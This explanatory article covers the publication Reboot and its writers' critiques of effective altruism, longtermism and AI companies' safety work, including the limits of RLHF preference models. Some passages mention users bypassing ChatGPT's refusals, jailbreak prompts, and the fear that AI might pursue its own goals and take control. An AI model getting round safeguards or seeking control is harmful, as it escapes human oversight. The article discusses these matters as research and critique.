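# Reboot on AI existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

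## What is Reboot, and who speaks for it?

Reboot is a US publication and community of technologists. Jasmine Sun and Jessica Dai founded it in 2020, when both were undergraduates, and volunteers have done most of the work since. Reboot publishes a newsletter of essays and interviews about technology and society, and a print magazine, *Kernel*. From 2022 onwards, several of its writers took up the question of whether AI might end humanity. They also wrote, mostly sceptically, about the people who worry about that most, namely the effective altruism movement and the companies that build AI while warning of its dangers.

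Several unrelated organizations and publications share the name. Reboot Democracy, where Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University writes about AI and democratic institutions, is the closest in subject. Reboot (2024) is a separate nonprofit, and Jessy Tolkan became its board chair that year. Magzter's *Reboot Magazine* is a trade magazine about business technology from BOSS Publishing.

### From lockdown project to print magazine

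Sun sent out the first newsletter on 8 April 2020. She and Dai were stuck at home in all-day Zoom classes and wanted "an excuse to speak with some of our favorite authors," as she recalled in a birthday letter from Reboot (2021). At first the newsletter mostly carried links to those conversations. After a year, they had hosted 19 author events, edited 11 guest essays and taken a group of undergraduates through an eight-week reading and writing fellowship. When *Kernel* launched later in 2021, Reboot had a little over 1,200 readers and more than 30 volunteers.

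In the same letter, Sun gave a more serious reason for carrying on. She felt that almost everything she read about technology was either written by people chasing profit or was "abstract doomsaying", and that neither matched how she and her friends lived with it. In *By And For Technologists*, a talk for Reboot's fifth year, Sun (2025) described the original aim as a vision of technology that "wasn't about total refusal or hype".

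Reboot is a fiscally sponsored nonprofit, meaning that an established charity takes in its donations and handles its legal affairs. Its past funders include the Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and Emergent Ventures. Reboot describes *Kernel* as biannual, but it published six issues between 2021 and 2026, which is closer to one a year. In 2025 it more than doubled its pay for a newsletter essay, to a still modest $750.

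Reboot's internal structure became more formal over time. In 2022 a core team of seven volunteers led the newsletter, magazine, fellowship and events, with what Sun (2022), in *State of Play*, described as a flexible hierarchy. The next year Reboot set up its first editorial board, with the two founders and six others, to shape its coverage for a year. Each editor published a note on the subjects they wanted to cover and invited anyone to send ideas. One editor was a law student who later took leave to run for the Georgia State Senate, and another worked at the Long Now Foundation. In 2024 two members left, and Reboot added six editors and a creative director. It repeated that contributors needed a clear perspective but no professional writing experience. Many writers come from the readership. Dai explained in New Public's *Are we forming online communities or self-segregating?*, a 2021 introduction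 to Reboot, that contributors were members of its Discord chat group who had spent time "reading and learning together."

The board looks more like a group of commissioning editors, each with their own area, than a committee that adopts positions. It does set Reboot's general direction, and in 2025 it agreed on a new mission, to be a publication "by and for technologists".

It is unclear who runs Reboot today, and whether Sun still directs the organisation around the magazine. Reboot's about page still names Sun and Dai as co-editors-in-chief and lists the 2023 board, including the two people who left in 2024. Sun introduced herself as director in the 2025 talk, but she has since become an independent writer on AI and Silicon Valley, and Omidyar Network's *Jasmine Sun* page lists Reboot among her previous roles. Jacob Sujin Kuppermann, a writer and ecologist from the Long Now Foundation who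 had been on the board since 2023, signed the *Editor's Note* in the magazine *Kernel*'s sixth issue as editor-in-chief in the summer of 2026. In *KERNEL SEASON IS HERE*, Kuppermann credited Shira Abramovich, Hannah Scott, Connie Liu and Tiny Lei as the core team.

### Progressive techno-optimism

Reboot's closest thing to a founding text is *take back the future!*, the essay with which Sun opened the first issue of *Kernel* in 2021. She had arrived at Stanford after the 2016 election, deeply sceptical of capitalism and the state, and was surprised to find that she liked the startup world's confidence that people can make things better. Academic critics gave her a fuller account of technology's harms, but many of their articles ended by rejecting a technology outright or by offering no alternative. Sun objected to this on strategic grounds, writing that to refuse technology wholesale means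 "ceding its power to myopic megacorporations".

She was equally critical of the optimists, from the cypherpunks of the 1980s, who wanted untraceable online identities to escape government, to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote the 2020 essay "It's Time To Build". In her view, they all let a small elite build first and leave the social questions to policymakers, who may lag decades behind. By the time anyone asks about fairness or access, she argued, large companies are entrenched and the public has got used to the damage. Her example was Amazon, whose customers came to accept harsh warehouse conditions in exchange for fast shipping.

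Sun instead proposed "progressive techno-optimism", the belief that thinkers, builders and organisers can together turn technology to ends they have chosen, provided they take politics, history and inequality seriously from the start. In practice this means refusing some things and building others. As examples of refusal, she listed San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition and the Google workers who rejected Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for drone vision software. Her examples of building were the encrypted messenger Signal, a free online tool for filing bankruptcy, and a New York ride company owned by its drivers, who earn eight to ten percent more per ride than drivers for its venture-backed rivals.

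Reboot's about page describes its people as "neither accelerationists nor Luddites". Accelerationists want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible; the current movement is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Luddites, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, are loosely people who reject technology. Sun called the position in between "techno-optimist" in a manifesto. Andreessen later published his own "techno-optimist" manifesto, far better known than Sun's, in which anyone who gets in the way of acceleration is the enemy. By 2025, Sun was tired of explaining that she had meant something else.

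A reader commented under the 2021 essay that people who think as technologists tend to see every situation as a problem for technology to solve, and that optimism makes this habit harder to question. The objection is fair, but Sun's list of refusals partly answers it, since it includes tools she thinks nobody should deploy.

The manifesto settles little about AI risk. It mentions AI as courtroom software that keeps Black defendants in prison for longer, as facial recognition and drone vision, and as a research field that a few companies dominate, but it does not mention extinction. Its core idea, that people can steer technology, is compatible with either side of the debate over existential risk. Someone who believes it may fear a catastrophe and work to avoid it, or may think the catastrophe far-fetched. The idea rules out only fatalism, the view that ever more powerful AI is coming whatever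 anyone decides. Sun also wrote that Reboot avoids "prescribing particular tactics or policy positions", and that disagreement was probable and even essential.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The radio programme Philosophy Talk, in *Effective Altruism* (2022), gave a demanding version in which morality requires people to do as much good as they can, even if that means putting strangers before their own family and friends. A typical result is a donation for mosquito nets, which protect children in poor countries from malaria.

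Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its strong form holds that an action should be judged mainly by its effects on the far future, because the people who may live then could vastly outnumber those alive now. Effective altruists need not be longtermists. Aaron Mayer, who had spent ten years in the movement, wrote in Reboot's *Replies To* feature in 2022 that longtermism was "still a minority view among EAs" and that most of the movement's funds went to global health and animal welfare.

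An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered, because the loss of potential would not be permanent.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including existential risk. Alignment, one part of it, is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. Writers often blur the two. In a footnote to *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai remarked that 80,000 Hours, an influential EA career-advice organisation, used the words interchangeably. She also summarised the fear that drives much of this work, which is that AI systems will surpass human reasoning, act faster than people can follow, and pursue their own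 goals at the expense of ours. This fear predates the field. Moore and Gottlieb, in their Stanford teaching notes *Alignment*, quote the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage.

People and money linked these ideas. Longtermists within EA looked for ways to prevent extinction, 80,000 Hours recommended technical alignment research as the highest-impact career path, and longtermist causes received new funding.

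### Whose views these are

"Reboot's stance on AI risk" is therefore imprecise shorthand, since the views belong to the people who signed them. Three of these people matter most.

Hal Triedman wrote the essay on effective altruism. He was a privacy engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, when he joined the editorial board in 2023. By 2024 he was a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, working on privacy, security and AI. An online bibliography lists the essay as Triedman, Ahlawat and Dai (2022), *Towards ineffective altruism*, but Reboot presented it as "Hal's essay". Dai was the newsletter's editor at the time and Archana Ahlawat edited the replies, so they were probably listed for their editing, and the argument is best credited to Triedman.

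Dai, who wrote the essay on alignment, is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where she studies machine learning and its effects on society. The Gradient reprinted her essay under the title *The Artificiality of Alignment*, with a note that it had first appeared in Reboot. Sun, who wrote the manifesto and gave the 2025 talk, has a degree in sociology and worked as a product manager at the newsletter company Substack until 2025. She now reports on the beliefs of the people who build AI. On her own site, she says she belongs to no camp, "AI critics, EA, pro-tech, whatever". She was a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026.

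Two of the three have been frank about the limits of their expertise. In *A conversation about ChatGPT*, from late 2022, Sun put questions about the newly released chatbot to members of the community who knew more about AI. She told readers that she had "no real training or knowledge about AI", and Dai, one of those she questioned, noted that language models and safety lay outside her own research. The other participants worked close to the technology but were not specialists in preventing catastrophe: Daniel Bashir, who worked on software for running machine-learning models and helped to run The Gradient; Nikhil Devraj, a graduate student in robotics; and Tommy Nguyen, who built data pipelines and product recommendations.

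A sixth participant, "Chad", is ChatGPT, which Sun had asked to play a 25-year-old engineer in a community of socially conscious technologists and to criticise the other answers. One of Chad's lines is a complaint that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not do enough about safety. It would be a mistake to quote that line as a Reboot writer's opinion, because ChatGPT generated it.

Reboot also publishes replies from people its writers criticise. A few weeks after Triedman's essay, it ran seven short replies. Two defended effective altruism. One was Mayer's, and the other came from Luke Sallmen, who worked on existential risk from AI at Redwood Research and made the case for taking extinction seriously. The other five leaned towards Triedman's side, though one, from an analyst at the UK Ministry of Justice, disputed his claim that values such as solidarity cannot be measured. That autumn, Sun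 listed "Replies To" as a continuing series, open to responses to any popular essay.

The main texts, with exact dates where Reboot's archive or the bibliography supplies them, are these:

- 2021: "Take Back the Future!", Sun's manifesto, in the first issue of *Kernel*.
- 27 January 2022: Reboot's *Peeling Back the PR*, an interview by Sun and Ahlawat with Karen Hao, then senior AI editor at the MIT Technology Review.
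- 22 May 2022: "Towards Ineffective Altruism", by Triedman, with the seven replies a few weeks later.
- 11 December 2022: the conversation about ChatGPT, which the archive lists under the title "Generative Ethics, Politics, and Epistemics".
- 2023: "The Artificiality of Alignment", by Dai.
- 2025: "By And For Technologists", Sun's talk on the new mission, from the San Francisco launch of *Kernel*'s fifth issue.

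## Why did Reboot writers object to effective altruism and longtermism?

Hal Triedman thought longtermists let guesses about the far future outweigh people who need help now. He also thought effective altruists were wrong to treat good as something to measure and then maximise, whether or not they were considering the far future.

A tweet by Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and critic of the big technology companies, prompted Triedman's May 2022 essay. He wrote that effective altruism and longtermism "scare me", but he began by conceding that billions of dollars for health charities or for ending factory farming are not on their face a bad thing. He also accepted that longtermism does not motivate most effective altruists.

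In the replies Reboot published, Aaron Mayer based his defence of effective altruism on the part that Triedman had conceded. Mayer had pledged to give away everything he earned above $70,000. His money went to a fund run by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which spent most of it on mosquito nets. He called effective altruism onerous and said he was always looking for a way out of it. But he had found no answer to the argument that people are dying now and he can do something about it, and Triedman's essay doesn't contain one.

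José Luis Ricón, who annotated the essay line by line on his blog, Nintil, complained that it mixes up effective altruism and longtermism. The complaint is mostly fair. Triedman distinguishes the two, but his conclusion condemns both even though nearly all his alarming examples concern longtermism.

### The hundred lives

Triedman's account of longtermism starts from the number of people who might ever live if humanity settles other worlds and learns to simulate conscious beings. The highest estimate he cites is 10⁵⁸. At that scale, an action with a one in a quintillion chance of affecting a minute fraction of those people has an expected value of more than ten billion lives changed. An expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, and this action would almost certainly achieve nothing.

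His main example is less extreme. He took it from Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by two Oxford philosophers. A donor, Shivani, has $10,000 and wants to do as much good as possible with it. She believes the following:

- There is a 1% chance of a transition to a world government within a century.
- Grants of $1 billion would raise the well-being of an average life under that government by 0.1%.
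- There is a 0.1% chance that this improvement lasts until the end of civilisation.
- A quadrillion people (10¹⁵) are still to come.

If the effect is proportional to the money, her donation does this much good:

10¹⁵ × 1% × 0.1% × 0.1% × ($10,000 / $1 billion) = 100 lives

A malaria charity that saves one life per $3,500 would save about 2.9 lives with the same money, which makes spending on the far future 35 times as effective in this comparison.

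The percentages are guesses, and because they are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same factor. If the chance of a world government is 0.03% rather than 1%, the advantage disappears. It also disappears if three of the guesses are each a little over three times too high. The guesses could also be too low, but it is hard to see what evidence could show whether the chance of a world government is 1% or 0.03%, so the example gives Shivani little reason to move her money. The quadrillion figure also depends on a guess that there is a 1% chance civilisation lasts a billion years with ten billion people per century.

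Triedman quoted the numbers correctly, but his ellipsis removed a qualification. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that the expected good would be 100 lives "by the lights of a utilitarian axiology" (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others). The 100 lives are the sum of tiny improvements to an enormous number of lives, not 100 people rescued from death. Anyone who rejects that kind of addition would not arrive at 100, so the missing words would have helped Triedman's case.

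In the paper's next paragraph, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion could reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. Shivani's $10,000 would then be worth 100,000 lives, about 35,000 times what the malaria charity achieves, so a 35-fold error would barely matter there. They admit that "one could debate these numbers", but say they need only one action with a reasonable chance of lasting influence.

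Greaves and MacAskill had also revised the paper almost a year before Triedman's essay appeared. The new version of *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) dropped the world-government sum and estimated the benefits of three other kinds of spending for three sizes of the future. The table gives the expected lives saved, or the equivalent in value, per $100.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
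|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the smallest future, where humanity never leaves Earth and never creates digital minds, asteroid detection is far less cost-effective than mosquito nets, and pandemic preparation is slightly less so. Only AI safety is still more cost-effective than nets, but it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

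This argument is much stronger than the one Triedman attacked. Even on the smallest estimate of the future population, both guesses would have to be about sixty times too high for AI safety to be a worse use of money than mosquito nets. Greaves and MacAskill find such pessimism unreasonable, though they have "some sympathy" with the objection that their numbers are arbitrary. The second guess looks more vulnerable. If money spent on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to help, its expected benefit is zero however many people are to come. Greaves and MacAskill consider that overly pessimistic too, but they are relying on judgement because they have no measurement of it.

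Luke Sallmen, who worked on AI risk, rejected the suggestion that longtermists act on tiny probabilities. In Reboot's replies, Sallmen wrote that the average longtermist puts the chance of an event that destroys humanity this century at about one in six, and challenged readers to write down their own odds for nuclear war and superintelligent AI. But Triedman was bothered by the chance that a given donor would prevent such a disaster, which Sallmen concedes is usually low.

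A high risk does make the astronomical numbers unnecessary. Even a 1% chance that everyone dies this century would mean 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. A commenter on Reboot similarly argued that nobody has to be a longtermist to worry about engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons and misaligned AI, because they threaten our own children. Triedman's essay barely addresses this version of the argument.

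### A licence for anything?

Triedman's most serious moral objection is that longtermism amounts to "a moral carte blanche on anything we do", short of causing human extinction. If the future holds enough value, any present harm is small by comparison.

He took an example from the statistician Olle Häggström, who usually defends longtermism. In it, the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Häggström had in mind, has put the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ lives. A millionth of that is ten billion, over a hundred times the population of Germany, so a president who relied only on this arithmetic would bomb the whole country.

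This argument is strong against maximising expected value with no other moral rules, but weaker against the people Triedman was writing about. One commenter, an effective altruist, described combining concern for consequences with ordinary duties such as honesty, kindness and loyalty, and thought most of the movement would agree. Greaves and MacAskill avoid the problem in their revised paper by comparing only options that do no net harm in the near term. But they do this to simplify a proof, and it wouldn't stop the president, so something other than the longtermist calculation has to.

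The same commenter turned the charge around. People who ignore the far future give themselves carte blanche over everyone who will live in it.

Triedman's other illustration misstated 80,000 Hours' position. He wrote that the organisation had just argued that effective altruists should not focus their careers on climate change. A reader pointed out in the comments on Reboot that the article said "we'd love to see more people working on this issue", and Ricón called Triedman's claim "patently false". 80,000 Hours did give climate change the lower ranking that offended Triedman, saying that, all else equal, it would be even more excited for someone to work on one of its top priorities. Not all longtermists rank climate change low. In their 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill listed it among the problems that could damage civilisation indefinitely, and named two climate organisations that Shivani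 might fund.

### Whose money, and where it goes

Triedman spent much of the essay on donors. Elon Musk had given millions to institutes that study existential risk, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had co-founded one at Cambridge. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had donated extensively to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The investor Peter Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism summit in 2013. He cautioned that these people are not a monolith, but Triedman worried that a small group of academics, backed by rich donors and prestigious universities, could guide how governments and investors shape the future.

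Ricón called this guilt by association, and noted that Musk wanted to settle other planets long before anyone had heard of effective altruism. That answers the suggestion that longtermism is false because billionaires like it, but not the political worry, which would stand even if longtermism were true. The money is still concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Roughly four-fifths of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and a little over $200 million came from other donors.

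Triedman's figures for the movement's spending are less reliable. Using Open Philanthropy's grants database for 2021, he counted $92 million for AI risk, $21 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $10.5 million for other global catastrophic risks. He rounded the total to $125 million and called it a larger share than any other individual cause received. But that total combines three causes, and it is still smaller than the support for GiveWell's recommendations alone, which Karnofsky and Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, reported as $300 million in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. They had not yet paid all of it out, which may be why Triedman missed it in the database. *Historical EA funding data*, a compilation of grants from several funders, lists about $400 million for global health in 2021, a figure its compiler thought surprisingly low.

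Grant databases are generally an unreliable basis for claims like this. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco first concluded that the movement's grantmaking was in steady decline, then withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied data on missing and unpublished grants.

Mayer was therefore right in 2022 that most of the money went to global health and animal welfare, and Triedman was right about the direction of change, at least at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Moore (2026) roughly estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that about 50% of all the money in 2025 went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks and 10% to animals, but that Coefficient Giving put about 50% of its own money into catastrophic risks and 35% into health. The balance may shift again, since Coefficient Giving has raised its near-term commitment for GiveWell's grants to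 $1 billion (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

### Measuring and maximising

Triedman's second objection was to effective altruism's method, and it would apply even if every effective altruist gave only to malaria charities. He described the method as defining good as a metric, finding the most effective way to move it, and putting large amounts of money into that. He proposed "ineffective altruism", which takes seriously the good that people cannot measure, or can measure but should not optimise. He asked how anyone could quantify the resilience of a neighbourhood.

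Several people told Triedman how to measure resilience and solidarity. Ricón suggested defining resilience and surveying residents repeatedly, or combining data on poverty, crime and drug abuse into an index. John Preston, the Ministry of Justice analyst, proposed measuring solidarity by asking people how many disagreements they had had that week and how they had supported others in their community. One commenter objected that any metric leaves out something that matters to somebody. Another replied that a measure can miss things and still be useful if it tracks what people care about closely enough. Triedman's critics have the stronger argument on measurement. His example of giving $10 to a homeless person is especially poor, as Ricón noted, because cash is among the easiest kinds of help to evaluate.

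Triedman said in the comments that he was also objecting to "the principle of *maximization*", and a reader asked what was wrong with it. The essay offers little beyond the complaint that maximising is a market value. Preston, who had disputed the point about measurement, came closer to an argument, writing in Reboot's replies that society is a complex system, so pushing hard on one metric brings trade-offs that nobody observes, and extreme optimisation usually reduces resilience.

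This criticism has some support inside the movement. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, explained that it has tried to make each extra dollar do equal good across areas by moving money to whichever area offers more. But many of its best grants, he wrote, came only after staff had recruited a founder or in effect built an organisation from nothing. He wanted more of this work, even though it competes with getting the most from the next dollar. Berger still aims to do the most good, so he does not share Triedman's view, but he thinks optimising each dollar can get in the way of that.

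Scott Fitsimones, a start-up founder, feared that a single framework would leave the same few causes overfunded while people neglected problems they were uniquely placed to solve. So far, more money has instead led GiveWell to widen its scope. In 2026 it lowered its bar for funding programmes from eight times its benchmark to six, and a growing team there looks at problems it had not traditionally covered, such as access to medical oxygen. But GiveWell still looks for cost-effective health and poverty programmes, so a campaign for bicycle lanes, one of Fitsimones's examples, would be unlikely to qualify.

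In her reply, Dai was sympathetic to the idea that no life is intrinsically worth more than another, but argued that adding lives up "papers over" differences in power and in how people experience the world. By that approach, working for racial justice or making sure that neighbours have housing and food would never count as the most effective thing to do. She also feared that talk of the greater good of humanity could excuse terrible outcomes.

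Counting lives does address one inequality, the gap between rich and poor countries, because money saves the most lives where people are poorest. A commenter on Reboot argued that giving a few thousand pounds to a homeless charity in a rich country means deciding not to save lives in a poor one. Philosophers can also give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and Greaves and MacAskill say their argument needs only minor changes if they do. Neither reply addresses Dai's main concern, the relations between people and the institutions they live under. A union that wins its members a say in how they work may save no lives, and giving extra weight to the poor would not account for that gain.

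### Mutual aid and seven generations

Triedman wanted to replace individual giving with "collective, democratic mutual aid", in which communities decide together what they value and look after their own members. Samson Zhang, a student, supported this idea in Reboot's replies. He asked "Good for whom?" and argued that lasting change comes from people working within their own communities, not from disinterested outsiders. A weakness of this idea is that a community can share only what it has, and the children Mayer's mosquito nets protect mostly live in places with very little.

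As an example of democratic decision-making, Triedman praised Chile, where 80% of voters had chosen to replace the constitution after the protests of 2019. Chileans then rejected one new draft in September 2022 and another in December 2023. He also praised Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, for online tools that help citizens reach consensus and for helping to keep Covid-19 largely out of the country for two years. Two commenters pointed out that Tang had been a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Triedman said such efforts are good partly because they are messy and inefficient, but he also called Taiwan's policies "highly effective" and seems to have admired them for their results.

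For the long term, he recommended a principle he attributed to the Iroquois constitution, that leaders should consider the effects of their decisions over seven generations. Because that span is finite, an unlimited future cannot outweigh the present. One reader noted that it roughly matches the generations a person might meet in a lifetime, from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren. Triedman then quoted the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that our immediate duties are to two generations, the present one and the next.

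A cut-off at seven generations gives no weight to anyone born later. Longtermists cannot accept this, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case fails if future well-being counts for even modestly less simply because it comes later. They note that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting because they hold that a person's date of birth doesn't affect how much their life matters. Triedman's better reason for stopping early is the practical one that claims about the very distant future are "unfalsifiable guesses". Greaves and MacAskill raised a similar worry in 2019, that the effects of our actions may fade until nobody can predictably influence the far future, and called it the most serious objection to their view.

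## Why did Reboot writers distrust AI companies' safety work?

While Triedman wrote about philosophers and donors, other Reboot writers were more worried about the companies that build AI. They doubted whether people should trust a business to describe its own systems or decide what makes them safe.

In January 2022, Karen Hao told Reboot how she checks AI companies' claims. When she began covering AI, she read five or ten papers a week and then called leading researchers, so when a start-up promised to "solve AGI in two years", she knew that most researchers disagreed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) She also asked company representatives about technical details, which sometimes caught them off guard and led them to be more honest about what their systems could do.

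Hao did not blame the people who worked at these companies and thought the fault might lie in the systems around them. Some of the smartest and kindest people she knew worked for technology companies that did not benefit society in the ways they advertised. She acknowledged that her method has limits. A reporter outside a company has to work with whatever data she can get, and Hao planned one investigation of Facebook around what a single data tool contained. Researchers can also misjudge how fast AI will improve, and those outside the companies cannot fully inspect the most powerful models.

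Sun discussed ChatGPT with Daniel Bashir that December, within two weeks of its release. ChatGPT refused to produce violent content or explain how to bully people, but users were already finding ways around the refusals. Bashir gave OpenAI credit for combining technical work with governance, but hesitated to call the refusals safeguards when people could bypass them so easily. Sun asked whether OpenAI should restrict its releases more. Bashir didn't think so, because other people can reproduce a model. OpenAI had withheld an earlier model, GPT-2, as too dangerous, but outsiders built an open version.

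Dai was more suspicious of OpenAI's motives. She called the filters "crude approximations" of what the company found acceptable, or of what it thought would get it cancelled or sued, and said it was hard to separate the two. Tommy Nguyen was more hopeful and looked forward to OpenAI's work on using AI to help people criticise AI.

When Sun asked what was riskiest about language models, she and Nguyen both described answers that look right but are wrong. Nguyen thought these could be disastrous once people asked about science, history or their health. Sun added that a chatbot's single, coherent voice makes its errors more believable. Dai replied that search engines and social platforms already had some of the same faults, and that the danger depended on what people used the models for. They still felt like a toy to her. By the following year, she was calling them useful and powerful, and had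 a much longer argument about the companies behind them.

### Whose intentions?

Dai began with Nick Bostrom's definition of alignment as making AI systems pursue "what the people building them are seeking to achieve". She asked who these people were and answered that they were private companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI said it was trying to build superintelligence despite the danger because it expected enormous benefits and thought that stopping its development would be difficult, as costs were falling and more people were joining in. Dai took this to mean that superintelligence would make someone a ton of money, "so might as well be us". She admitted that this was the cynical reading, and believed that most people at OpenAI sincerely cared about the work and its effects on society. But she argued that a company's objectives differ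 from its employees', and that revenue would always be among OpenAI's. She found Anthropic's reasoning more measured. Anthropic argued that researchers must study the most capable models to understand their risks. Yet it also had a glossy product page and was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a time.

The technical definition of the problem also left open whose goals should count. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its human wants. This is called intent alignment, and it gives engineers something they can work on. Dai objected that the human may want something bad, and that people in a divided society often want incompatible things. Both points are correct, but they show only that intent alignment is incomplete. It is still useful, because an AI that ignored everyone's intentions would be dangerous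 whatever values people chose.

Dai argued that commerce lets AI companies avoid the harder questions. It is easier to choose values that make a product generally useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to average people's opinions than to deal with their disagreements. She compared AI companies to social media platforms, whose business model leads them to moderate as little as they can. A company selling a general-purpose model likewise wants few restrictions on it, and OpenAI planned to set minimal rules that customers could adapt. She also pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement.

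This is good evidence that the companies have a motive to cut corners, but Dai does not identify a safety measure that either company dropped for money. Her 2022 remark suggests that the same pressure can also produce restrictions, since a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity will add filters. Commercial pressure probably makes companies relaxed only about problems that wouldn't embarrass them.

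Dai also doubted that a company's legal structure would restrain it. In 2023, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, which had a legal duty to consider a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Only stockholders could sue it for neglecting that purpose, and there was little precedent for such a case. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, but the cap was 100 times their investment.

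Both arrangements have since changed. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its business had become a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation, with ordinary shares instead of capped profits. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Fortune reported that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, that its trustees may not directly hold company stock, and that the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders will have almost no control, so they could not easily force Anthropic to put profit before safety. But the arrangement gives the founders a great deal of power, and Anthropic still needs revenue to pay for its computing. Dai's argument was mainly about that need, which no share structure removes.

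### From comparisons to a chatbot

Dai's technical criticism concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. It works like this:

1. A company trains a base model on a very large amount of text. The model can answer questions, but it might also spew obscenities.
2. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted answers that were helpful, harmless and honest (OpenAI's research papers said "truthful").
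3. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which gives a score to any answer, including answers that no rater has seen.
4. They then adjust the first model so that it produces answers with high scores, usually while limiting how far it can drift from the base model.

In RLAIF, the AI-feedback variant, another AI model makes the choices in step 2 by following written principles. Anthropic used this method for Claude and called it Constitutional AI. Dai wrote that a company would ideally ask all eight billion people how they felt about every possible output, and that the preference model is a substitute. She thought the method was almost perfectly suited to improving products, and joked that focus groups were the original human feedback.

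RLHF still has an important but narrower role. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) described RLHF and its variants as the dominant approach to safety training and to teaching models to follow instructions. The largest gains in reasoning had come from tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as mathematics and programming.

### What a preference score leaves out

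In 2023, Dai noted that enough comparisons might produce a good universal model of human preferences, if such a model exists.

A standard preference model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and predicts the probability that a rater will choose A:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the model fits the data best when

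r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Suppose instead that every rater is torn and picks A 60% of the time. A still wins 60% of comparisons, so the model learns the same gap of 0.41. Nobody in this group minds much which answer the chatbot gives, whereas in the first case a chatbot that always gives A disappoints two people in five every time. More anonymous comparisons of these two answers would not help, because both groups produce the same data. The company would have to record who chose what and ask the same people again.

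The scores also don't reflect how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. As an illustration, suppose 80 users each gain one unit of benefit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 20 each lose ten. The total loss is 200 units and the total gain only 80, but the preference model counts 80 votes to 20 in favour of leaving it out.

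Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are many possible answers, a standard preference model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an answer for beating the others on average. Raters can therefore gain influence by misreporting what they prefer. To address this, the researchers had the model learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. This method detected the conflict in data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the researchers also penalised answers with a wide range, the model favoured far fewer of the harmful answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

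Dai later studied the problem herself. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) wrote that researchers had focused "almost exclusively" on predicting preferences about new answers and had neglected how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Voting theory covers the second task, but it usually assumes that every voter ranks a fixed list of candidates. An RLHF rater sees only a few of the unlimited possible answers, so Dai and Fleisig rewrote some of the theory's basic requirements. One is that if everyone prefers one answer to another by more than a set margin, the preference model must do so too. They also separated preferences that a company can tailor to each user from judgements that have to apply to everyone. They thought the problems were tractable, and rejected the idea that voting theory's impossibility results make public input hopeless.

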